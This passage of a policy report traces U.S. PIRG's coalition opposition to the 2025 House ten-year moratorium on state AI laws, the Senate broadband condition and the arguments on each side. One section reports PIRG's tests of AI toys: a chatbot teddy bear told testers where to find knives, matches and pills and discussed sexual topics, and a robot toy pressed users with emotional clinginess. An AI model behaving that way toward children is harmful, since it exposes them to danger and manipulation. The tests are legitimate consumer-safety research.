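# U.S. PIRG's opposition to the 2025 ten-year ban on state AI laws

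## What the ten-year ban would have done

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The bill headed this provision "Moratorium", and it became known by that name. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (U.S. PIRG), a consumer advocacy organisation, signed two coalition letters opposing it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

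U.S. PIRG is the national office of a federation of independent state PIRGs and lobbies for them in Washington. The state groups founded it in 1983, according to Annenberg Classroom's *U.S. PIRG*. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the PIRGs, counts 47 state affiliates. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a separate body that does research and public education, dates from 1984, according to InfluenceWatch's *U.S. PIRG Education Fund*. PIRG campaigns have covered clean air and water, identity theft, prescription drugs and voting rights. The group says in *About us* that it takes no corporate or government money and relies on small individual donations, though Annenberg Classroom reports that in 2008 U.S. PIRG received about as much from foundation grants as from individuals.

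Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Congress often does this by writing a national rule that replaces the states' rules. It can also block state rules without replacing them, as the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws would have done.

The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, but the Senate can pass a reconciliation bill on spending and revenue by simple majority. The bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, which dates from the 1980s, according to Higher Ed Dive. The rule bars provisions that have no effect on the federal budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to another aim. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, reviews the text, and a provision that fails her review needs 60 votes to stay in.

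### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press. It printed the draft for its May 13 markup, the session at which a committee debates and amends a bill (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025). The full House passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on May 22 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

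The first part of Section 43201 gives the Commerce Department $500 million for the government's own computers, to replace old business systems with commercial AI and improve cybersecurity. The moratorium is in subsection (c). Under the version of *H.R. 1* that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, for ten years from enactment no state or "political subdivision" of a state, including cities and counties, could enforce its own law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce.

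Under the ban, states could still have passed AI laws and kept their existing ones, but state officials could not have enforced them until 2035. The bill does not define "enforce", so the courts would probably have had to decide whether the ban also covered a private person's lawsuit under a state AI law.

The definitions are broad. An AI system is any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a product with one small AI component counts. An automated decision system need not use AI. It is any computational process, including one based on statistical modelling or data analytics, that produces a simple output such as a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A tenant-screening score from an ordinary statistical formula would seem to fit. The Senate later reused this definition, and Senator Maria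 Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, autonomous vehicles and the models used to set utility rates.

A state law could escape the moratorium if it met all of these conditions:

- **Purpose.** Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline things like licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helps people adopt AI.
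- **Requirements.** It places no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax. There are two exceptions: requirements under federal law, and requirements under a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way.
- **Fees.** Any fee or bond is reasonable, reflects costs, and is the same for comparable systems without AI.

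The exemption joins these conditions with "and", so a law would have had to meet all of them. The drafters evidently wanted to spare generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whether or not AI is involved, since they mentioned them. But the main purpose of a fraud statute, for example, is not to help companies deploy AI, so the exemption, read literally, would not have covered it. A state attorney general would have had to argue that the statute does not "regulate" AI and so falls outside the ban. A judge would have had to decide, and might well have agreed.

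The moratorium also exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. This exemption was added late and is missing from the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025) as reported, the text that went to the House floor on May 20. It would have helped a state that makes some use of AI a crime, but done little for consumer-protection rules, which often rest on civil penalties.

Section 43201 would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules. Its four subsections cover the appropriation, the uses of the money, the moratorium and the definitions, and none directs an agency to write standards for private companies. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to businesses, lists California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah as states with AI laws that the moratorium would have preempted, along with more than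 1,000 bills then pending in state legislatures.

### The Senate's broadband condition

The House version had poor prospects under the Byrd rule. A provision with no direct budgetary effect can survive if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does have such an effect. The House had put the moratorium next to $500 million for the Commerce Department's computers, but LawAI, a legal think tank, said it "strains credulity" to call a decade of nationwide preemption a necessary condition of that purchase. LawAI pointed to the minimum wage increase that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021.

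On June 5, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, released a rewrite that attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for building internet networks. Congress created BEAD in 2021 and had the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divide the money among 56 states and territories. The shares range from $27 million for the U.S. Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) by Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel.

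The advocacy group TCAI published the June 5 text in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The text would have added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. If a state broke the moratorium, NTIA could not have committed more BEAD money to it and could have taken back grants already awarded. States would have had to certify their compliance. The text loosened the exemption for generally applicable laws, which no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems alike, but removed the exemption for criminal penalties.

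This draft still contained a flat prohibition. One subsection cut off the money, and the next barred any "eligible entity", meaning a state or territory in the program, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, whether or not it accepted more money from the program. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), considered this too close to the House version to survive the Byrd rule. Cruz's staff then revised the draft again, so that the moratorium became a "temporary pause", still ten years long, that applied to states that received BEAD commitments after the bill became law.

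Senate parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21, and Senate Democrats announced the decision. Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025) that the moratorium would therefore not need 60 votes. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote in *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) that the link to federal spending had "smoothed the path".

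### How much money a state would have risked

Cruz published the revised text on June 25, and he and Cantwell immediately disagreed about what it did. According to Cruz, a state risked only a share of the new $500 million. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the one-page summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, describes the pause as "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". On this reading, only states that wanted the new money would have to suspend their AI laws. Cantwell said the text put all $42.45 billion at risk.

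The disagreement is about the word "obligated". An agency obligates money when it legally commits it, which can be long before it pays anything out. By the end of 2024, NTIA had obligated all of the original BEAD fund to the states. The new condition applied to money obligated after the bill became law, so Cruz's side reasoned that it would affect only the $500 million. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

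Critics found several routes by which the condition could reach the old money anyway:

- The funding bar covered amounts for carrying out "this section", and the section in question is the whole BEAD statute. Weiner observed that if the drafters had meant only the new $500 million, a simple cross-reference would have done it.
- The bar also applied to money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee". Subgrantees are the internet providers that actually build the networks. NTIA had committed money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the providers.
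- Every state had to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, even one that wanted none of the new money.
- NTIA could cancel a non-compliant state's existing grant. If it then awarded the money again, that would be a new obligation, with the moratorium attached.

Cantwell used Utah as an example. The state had a BEAD allocation of $317 million, which it had not yet passed on to providers, and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, the money would be frozen until Utah certified that it had stopped enforcing that law, and if Utah refused, NTIA could take the grant back and give it to states that had complied.

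NTIA would also have had leverage without cancelling anything. The federal government still held most of the original money, and states needed further NTIA approvals to draw on it. Weiner pointed out that the agency can attach conditions to those approvals, and that its BEAD decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, did not help Cruz's case when he posted that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" by creating a single national standard. The bill contained no such standard, and the Center for American Progress argued that an optional program could hardly produce one unless every state had to join.

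Cruz's reading explains the word "obligated" much better than it explains the certification and clawback clauses, which would be odd to impose on states that had turned down the new money. In a LawAI commentary, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) were not certain how a court would rule but thought the text most likely applied to all $42.45 billion.

### The parliamentarian's ruling

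MacDonough reopened her review that week. She met with Cruz and Cantwell on the night of June 25, and the next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked Cruz to rewrite the provision, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. MacDonough ruled on June 27. According to Senate Democrats, she said the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios interpreted this to mean that the text had to clearly exclude the older BEAD money, in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

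New text appeared the same day. The Center for American Progress found that the new text dealt with nearly all the problems the group had raised, though the group was still worried about one leftover phrase about the appropriation. On June 30, however, Arnold and Bullock still considered both of their objections relevant to the latest draft.

One of those objections, unrelated to BEAD, concerned private companies' ability to invoke the moratorium. The text said that states may not enforce their AI laws, and courts have read similar wording in other statutes as allowing private companies to invoke it. An AI company sued by a state could have raised the moratorium as a defence, or gone to federal court first for a declaration that the state law was unenforceable. Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but they did not think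 a grant condition could include a right for outsiders to sue over that promise. It appeared to them that MacDonough had not ruled on this point.

The ruling left Cruz with a much weaker provision than the House's, which gave states no choice. If the new provision kept strictly to MacDonough's condition, a state could decline the money and keep its AI laws. After setting aside $25 million for negotiating bulk contracts, the bill would have provided about $8.5 million to each of the 56 states and territories if the rest were split evenly. It seems unlikely that California or Colorado would have suspended its AI laws for that amount.

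Senators could still remove the provision on the floor. Axios calculated that four Republicans would have to vote to strip it, along with every Democrat. By June 25, three Republicans had already come out against the original moratorium: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

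## What U.S. PIRG said and signed, and with whom

On June 25, the day Cruz published his revised text, U.S. PIRG was one of about 140 organisations that wrote to the Senate to oppose the moratorium. It had signed a similar letter to the House in May. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led both letters. U.S. PIRG seems to have made no separate statement about the moratorium.

### U.S. PIRG's own record

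There is no known press release or other statement on the moratorium from U.S. PIRG, action alert asking its members to contact Congress, staff comment in the press, or statement from a state PIRG. Because there are so many state groups, it is quite possible that one of them commented locally.

Other signers made separate public statements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) announced on May 21 that it had joined the letter to the House. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), published on the day of the vote, reported that the federation's members had called their senators. U.S. PIRG either did nothing similar or left little record of it.

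The group was lobbying Congress during these months, and it had to disclose what about. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby report the issues they worked on each quarter, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the staff who did the work. U.S. PIRG's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June covers the House's whole consideration of the moratorium and all of the Senate's except the day of the vote. In it, the group disclosed work on:

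- the right to repair, meaning laws that let owners and independent shops fix products, from cars to military equipment
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, and its public database of complaints
- clean water, including money for a federal fund that pays for water projects
- price transparency in health care
- the Clean Fuel Production Credit, a tax credit for makers of low-emission fuels, which the Senate's reconciliation bill would have expanded

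U.S. PIRG did not list AI among the issues it disclosed lobbying on. It lobbied both chambers on the bill that contained the moratorium, but the only part of the bill it disclosed working on was the fuel tax credit, which it did not want expanded.

The report lists two lobbyists, Isaac Bowers, who handled the budget bill, and Michael Litt. Litt is the group's director for consumer campaigns and runs its national campaign to protect consumers on Wall Street, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Speaker Biographies* (2025). The group's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September, the quarter that opened with the Senate vote, has no AI item either. Its closest item is support for a bill on homebuyers' privacy.

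Demand Progress disclosed far more in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June. The U.S. Senate's copy lists the bill's preemption of state AI laws under five headings and names two lobbyists who worked on it, Sean Vitka and Emily Peterson-Cassin.

The gap in U.S. PIRG's reports would mean more if the group always reported the letters it joined. It used to report at least some. The U.S. Senate's copy of its *Lobbying Report* (2022) for January to March of that year lists several group letters with their dates, including one to congressional leaders about children's privacy. All the dated letters are under headings that name the same lobbyist, Edmund Mierzwinski. The tobacco entry, which a colleague handled, mentions only "numerous letters". Mierzwinski does not appear in either 2025 report, and neither lists a group letter on any subject.

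The reports are poor evidence about letters, because U.S. PIRG signed at least two in the second quarter of 2025 and listed neither. They are better evidence about direct lobbying, because if Bowers or Litt had spent much time on the moratorium, U.S. PIRG would probably have listed it alongside the fuel credit.

The Student PIRGs, the network's campus groups, also lobbied in Washington that year, meeting with more than 75 congressional offices. *Lobby Day 2025* (Student PIRGs, 2025) lists textbook prices, the right to repair, clean water and clean-energy incentives among their subjects. The students did not claim the list was complete, and their visits may have come before the moratorium existed.

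### The letters of May and June

Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) went to Speaker Mike Johnson, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and the members of Congress on May 19. The Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the moratorium on May 14, but the full House had not yet voted. The signers asked Congress to reject the provision outright and did not suggest a shorter ban or wider exemptions. They wanted federal protections as well as state ones.

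Demand Progress sent its June 25 letter, under the same title, to Majority Leader John Thune, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and the other senators. It reused most of the May text word for word and mainly added a paragraph on the broadband condition, which did not exist in May. The signers called the condition "budgetary blackmail" and argued that the threat to BEAD money made the provision worse.

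They also rejected in advance any compromise Cruz might offer, writing, "Bluntly, there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable." This included the narrower version that MacDonough allowed two days later.

In May the signers warned that a company "making" a harmful algorithm would escape accountability, and in June they changed this to "making or using". Landlords, insurers and employers often buy such software, so the added words cover many of the businesses that consumers deal with.

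Apart from the paragraph on broadband, little in the June letter dealt specifically with Cruz's Senate draft. The signers still described a "total immunity provision" that blocked enforcement of all state and local AI laws for a decade. That description somewhat overstated the House text, which had exemptions, and fit the Senate's funding condition even less well. The old wording was not exactly a mistake, since the signers opposed both versions.

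After the vote, U.S. PIRG signed another letter, led by Demand Progress' Education Fund and sent to President Trump on July 23. The signers objected to reports that his administration's AI Action Plan would include preemption, and this time they opposed any AI moratorium, not just the one in the budget bill.

### The coalition

Demand Progress comes first in the list of signers, and the rest follow in roughly alphabetical order. U.S. PIRG is near the end, just after the Transparency Coalition (TCAI). The signers of the May letter included:

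- consumer groups, such as the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen, the National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Action
- unions, such as the Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT, National Nurses United and a union of workers at Google's parent company
- civil rights groups, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Southern Poverty Law Center, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance
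- artists' groups, such as the American Federation of Musicians, Actors' Equity, the Costume Designers Guild and Dance/USA
- technology and AI safety groups, such as EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation

Greenpeace USA signed too, as did the national association of school superintendents, a branding company and the University of Essex in England.

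These organisations do not normally act as a bloc. In both letters about the budget bill, they wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on some of its other provisions but were united against the moratorium. Few if any of them are conservative, which was a weakness because the moratorium's opponents needed Republican votes in the Senate.

The June list is the same as the May list except that it adds the Center for American Progress Action Fund. Since so little changed in five weeks, Demand Progress may have carried the names over and let groups object. Americans for Responsible Innovation was no longer on the list by July, so the groups that stayed presumably chose to.

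Demand Progress ran public campaigns as well as collecting signatures. On the day of the vote, Demand Progress (2025) announced that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", a phrase that may cover more than the moratorium. With Encode and the Tech Oversight Project, two of the other signers, it had also started a campaign to track senators' votes and mobilise their constituents. In June 2026 it organised a similar letter from 130 groups against a new preemption bill, according to Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

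U.S. PIRG may have done no more than reply to an email agreeing to sign. A signature is still a public commitment, so it is fair to say that the group opposed the moratorium and, from June 25, every version of it. It is less safe to attribute each of the letters' arguments to U.S. PIRG, because the lead organisation usually circulates a nearly finished text for others to sign or decline. A group that agrees with the demand will often sign even if it finds a sentence or two overstated. U.S. PIRG may have commented on a draft or supplied some of the wording, but nothing on record indicates that it did.

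It is just as uncertain whether U.S. PIRG discussed the moratorium with senators. Bowers or Litt could have brought it up at a meeting about repair or the fuel credit and considered it too minor to include in the quarterly report. The signature commits only U.S. PIRG, and neither the U.S. PIRG Education Fund nor any state PIRG is on the lists.

### Letters from the other coalition

A second coalition, with many of the same members, was writing to Congress at the same time. On May 21, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, announced a letter from 77 groups opposing the moratorium. It led the effort with Encode Justice, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. It is unclear whether U.S. PIRG was one of the 77.

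Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation then led a June 30 letter to the Senate opposing a last-minute rewrite of the moratorium. More than 130 organisations signed, including conservative ones such as the Center for Arizona Policy. After the vote, mostly the same coalition wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose any revival of the ban.

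U.S. PIRG is not among the named signers of the June 30 letter or the follow-up. The Consumer Federation of America signed both, but Public Citizen and the National Consumer Law Center are also missing from the June 30 letter, and Demand Progress did not sign the follow-up. U.S. PIRG's absence is therefore not evidence that it had changed its mind.

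## The consumer-protection case and the replies to it

The May and June letters made four main arguments against the moratorium. They said that companies would escape accountability even for harm they could foresee, and that state regulators would lose the information they need to enforce ordinary laws. They also said that Congress was offering consumers nothing in exchange, and that people will adopt AI only if they have reason to trust it. U.S. PIRG is not known to have added an argument of its own.

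### The harms in the letters

Demand Progress and the other signers called the harms from AI "already well-documented", but their footnotes for them lead to news stories:

- For chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors, they cited a PCMag article about Meta's AI.
- For chatbots that encourage minors to hurt themselves or others, they cited an NPR report on a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. These were allegations that no court had yet decided.
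- For biased health-care decisions, they cited a 2023 Axios article on AI and diagnosis.
- For sexual deepfakes of women and girls, they cited a CNN article from 2024 that offered advice on the problem.
- For software that sets rents, they cited nothing.

There was better evidence for some of these. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee paper against the moratorium, evidently came from the committee's Democrats. It cites a medical journal study of software meant to predict sepsis in hospital patients. The software predicted poorly and wore staff out with alerts. On rents, the paper names RealPage, a company that recommended rents to landlords based on their competitors' prices. The paper and the letters share several sentences almost word for word, so they are not independent.

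A harm counts against the moratorium only if the moratorium would have removed a remedy for it. Price-fixing by landlords breaks federal antitrust law, which the Justice Department had used to sue RealPage in 2024. On May 19, the date of the House letter, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes without the consent of the people depicted. The chatbot cases are better examples for the signers because the families were relying on state law. Their claims rested on general rules about defective products and negligence, so the moratorium's effect on them would have depended on its scope.

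### The claim of "total immunity"

The signers wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Supporters of the ban replied that many existing laws would still have applied. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) listed state laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products, along with the common law, under which people sue for negligence. Federal law would also have applied. Frazier and Thierer quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that there is no AI exemption from existing laws.

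In 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that the state's existing consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI. Frazier and Thierer cited the advisory to argue that states did not need special AI laws, while the signers cited it as an example of the enforcement that the moratorium would bar.

The disagreement arose because the House exemption for generally applicable laws was badly drafted. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the "and" that joined its conditions, in comments that Hendrix (2025) collected in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. He added that "regulate" ordinarily means to control, not to single out. A speed limit regulates trucks without mentioning them, and privacy and consumer laws regulate AI in the same way. One House member told critics to read the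 bill, but Venzke thought they had read it correctly. The House had revised other parts of the provision but left the "and" in place.

Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate ways for a law to qualify, in effect reading the "and" as an "or". That is not the literal meaning, but a court might well have read the text the same way. Hardly any law applies to everyone and also exists mainly to promote AI, so the literal reading gives the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. Courts also often presume that Congress did not mean to displace a state's traditional powers, though Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether this presumption holds when Congress expressly preempts state law.

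The exemption had another weakness, which is harder to resolve by interpretation. A general law had to treat AI the same way as other systems that "provide comparable functions". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, also writing for Hendrix, objected that many uses of AI, such as realistic deepfakes and facial recognition, have no earlier counterpart. He expected courts to need years to sort this out. The Senate Commerce Committee paper went much further, and a judge would be very unlikely to agree with it. It concluded that the exemption saved no state laws, so that someone could direct a self-driving car to do 90 mph in a school zone with immunity from state speeding laws.

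Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, took a middle position. In *Policy analysis*, based on the committee's draft, he wrote that the moratorium would probably spare civil rights, consumer and privacy laws that treat a harm the same way whether or not AI is involved. It would have blocked the special rules on automated decisions in most of the 19 comprehensive state privacy laws. He was unsure about Illinois' law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans.

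Months after the bill, Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, still found very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means. His example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act. It forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI. He expected different courts to reach different answers.

"Total immunity" was therefore an overstatement. Federal law and state criminal penalties would have remained, and most general state law probably would have too. Companies would have been free of nearly every civil rule states had written specifically for AI, and they could have tried a new argument against other state rules.

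### Transparency, and the example of Colorado

The signers also argued that general laws would be hard to use without AI laws. If nobody can find out how a system reached its decision, they wrote, state regulators may be unable to enforce even tort or antidiscrimination law. This argument is stronger than the one about immunity because it applies even if the exemption worked as its drafters intended.

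Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about education, banking, hiring and health care. As of June 2025, it was due to take effect in February 2026. The law required businesses to disclose their use of AI to people, let them correct their data and let them appeal decisions that went against them, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*. Only the state attorney general could enforce it.

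Under Colorado's law, an applicant whom a Denver employer rejects because hiring software gave her a low score would be entitled to notice, correction and an appeal. The House text would have blocked these requirements because they applied to AI and not to comparable systems without it. Nobody else could have enforced them in the attorney general's place, because the law gave individuals no right to sue.

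Other laws would still have protected her in some cases. If the software marked her down for her race or sex, the employer would have broken federal civil rights law. It would also have broken Colorado's anti-discrimination law, unless a court read the exemption literally. If the software's maker had lied to its customers about what the product did, the state's consumer-protection law would probably have applied.

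But she would first have had to suspect that software was involved. A court can order a company to hand over its records once a lawsuit is under way, but that helps only someone who already has grounds to sue. A rejected borrower would have been better off, because federal law makes lenders give reasons for refusing credit, while employers have no such general duty.

Frazier and Thierer suggested that states could get around the problem with neutral laws. For example, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. That example would have failed because "automated decision systems" was one of the three categories the moratorium covered, and a general law had to apply equally to systems outside all three. In his comment for Hendrix, Thierer welcomed the moratorium as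 a limit on "backdoor AI regulation" through rules on automated decisions. Colorado would have had a better chance with a law requiring employers to explain every rejection, whether a person or a machine made it, but that would have burdened far more businesses than SB 24-205 did.

SB 24-205 had problems of its own. In the same collection, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, mocked the law's definitions, under which calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI unless they become a substantial factor in an important decision. A state task force had spent months trying to agree on changes and failed. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, supported a federal pause of several years so that Congress could write a national law. KUNC reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, wanted to delay SB 24-205 but opposed the moratorium.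 His position shows that someone could think the law was not ready and still want Colorado to be able to fix it.

In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

### No federal protection in exchange

The signers complained that Congress had failed to pass comprehensive protections and would now stop the states from filling the gap. The moratorium contained no replacement rules, so its supporters defended preempting state laws without them. Frazier and Thierer cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies out of the phone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Congress did not replace those state rules and taxes with a new tax or regulatory scheme, and the internet flourished.

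The tax law is a precedent, but a much narrower one. It stopped one kind of tax, at first for three years, whereas the moratorium would have stopped rules on AI in hiring, insurance, medicine and many other areas for ten. Zweifel-Keegan noted that taxes on online sales are clearly tied to interstate commerce, while the connection is looser for AI. Congress later made the tax ban permanent, which is a reason to doubt assurances that the AI ban would be temporary.

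Frazier and Thierer also observed that Congress could have passed AI laws at any time during the ten years. But the moratorium would have made this less likely. AI companies want a federal law largely because it would free them from state laws, and the moratorium would have done so without requiring them to accept any federal rules.

The signers' supporting claim that preemption would contradict a Trump administration memo on "high impact" AI is weak. The memo governs federal agencies' own use of AI, so the administration could follow it and still oppose state regulation of private companies' AI.

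### Trust and adoption

The signers argued that rules help new technologies spread. They gave the industrial revolution and the automobile as examples and cited no evidence for either. Frazier and Thierer drew the opposite lesson from the internet, which they said succeeded because Congress did not try to solve every hypothetical problem in advance.

The histories of cars and the internet settle little about whether adoption depends on regulation. Americans bought cars in enormous numbers before Congress set national safety standards in 1966, so trust in regulation cannot have been essential to adoption. But injured drivers could sue carmakers long before then, and the signers explicitly listed liability as a source of trust. The internet also grew up under general consumer law. Both examples are consistent with companies being held responsible for harm under ordinary law, so the argument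 depends on how much of that law the moratorium would have left in place.

### The patchwork, its costs and China

The main argument for the ban was that AI products cross state lines and companies cannot reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, called AI "plainly interstate commerce" and said businesses would find it impossible to comply with so many different rules. Frazier and Thierer cited bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each of which would have required AI developers to file its own kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. They argued that a large company can absorb the costs, but that they add up for a start-up.

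The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, took the same side. In its *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers*, Yaël Ossowski warned that companies selling nationwide would follow California's rules everywhere, so Californians would in effect legislate for Kansas. This is a serious objection on democratic grounds, since people in Kansas cannot vote in California. But it is hard to reconcile with the patchwork argument, because companies that adopt the strictest state's rules nationwide are following one set of rules rather than 50.

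The Consumer Federation of America replied that the patchwork of state laws barely existed. Writing for the federation in *Senators, Vote to Remove this Dangerous AI Moratorium*, Winters said that states had introduced many bills but passed very few, and that many of the laws they had passed were procedural or supported AI development. He argued that Congress should write a national standard if state laws came into conflict. The Center for American Progress also pointed out that legislators propose thousands of bills every session and that most never pass.

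This is a good answer to anyone who cites the 1,000 pending bills as if they were laws, but states had passed more than "very few" suggests. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who opposed the moratorium, told Hendrix that two-thirds of states had laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half had laws on deceptive election material. These laws are narrow and require little of honest businesses, so they hardly amount to the burden that the moratorium's supporters described. Broad laws like Colorado's were rare. Supporters could fairly reply that they were worried about the next ten years, and that a patchwork of state laws is easier to prevent than to undo.

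Supporters of the moratorium gave less evidence for the argument about international competition than its prominence would suggest. Cruz put beating China in the title of his summary, and Americans for Tax Reform warned that the United States would fall behind without the moratorium, but neither estimated how much state laws were slowing American companies. The effect surely depends on the law. Audits of the most advanced models could delay the companies that compete with China's, but requiring a Denver employer to tell applicants about its hiring software would make very little difference to that competition.

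### Later evidence: the toy tests

In November 2025, more than four months after the Senate vote, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of AI toys. The tests were not part of the moratorium debate, but they are the PIRG network's own research on how AI can harm consumers, whereas the letters relied on other people's reporting.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots, priced from $97 to $199. One, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The others were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that encourage children to keep playing, privacy and parental controls. They asked the toys about sex, drugs, violence and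 dangerous household objects, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics or send the child to an adult, but they were less careful about household dangers. With the user's age set to five, Miko 3 told the researchers where to find matches. Kumma told them where to find matches, knives and pills, and when they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to strike a match.

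Kumma behaved much worse in longer conversations. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 could barely recall the previous question, which made it duller but also harder to lead into bad behaviour. It was also sometimes the clingiest of the three, and told one researcher that it would feel "very sad" if the user left.

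Three working toys are far too few to support a claim about AI toys in general. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, and Murray and colleagues described their results as simply a sample. In the Kumma conversations, adults introduced the subject of "kink" and in one case pressed it persistently, which the researchers admitted a child was unlikely to do. The tests show that a toy on sale could fail badly, but they don't show how often one would fail with a real child.

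A separate test had a similar result. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" based on tests of three toys, including Miko 3.

OpenAI quickly responded to the findings by suspending FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*. Curio replied that it had designed its safeguards carefully, and Miko's maker said that facial recognition was optional and that the images stayed on the robot. The National (2025) reported that FoloToy changed Kumma after an internal safety audit. In December, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal described Kumma's conversations in a letter asking toymakers about their safeguards (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

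Murray and colleagues did not connect the toys to the fight over state AI laws. The two government actions they described were both federal: a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

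## How the Senate removed the ban, and the attempts to revive it

MacDonough's ruling of June 27 let Cruz keep the moratorium in the bill, but a simple majority of senators could still vote it out. Over the weekend, Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, one of the moratorium's first Republican critics. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a compromise that would cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some kinds of state law (Insurance Journal, 2025), but she abandoned it the next day.

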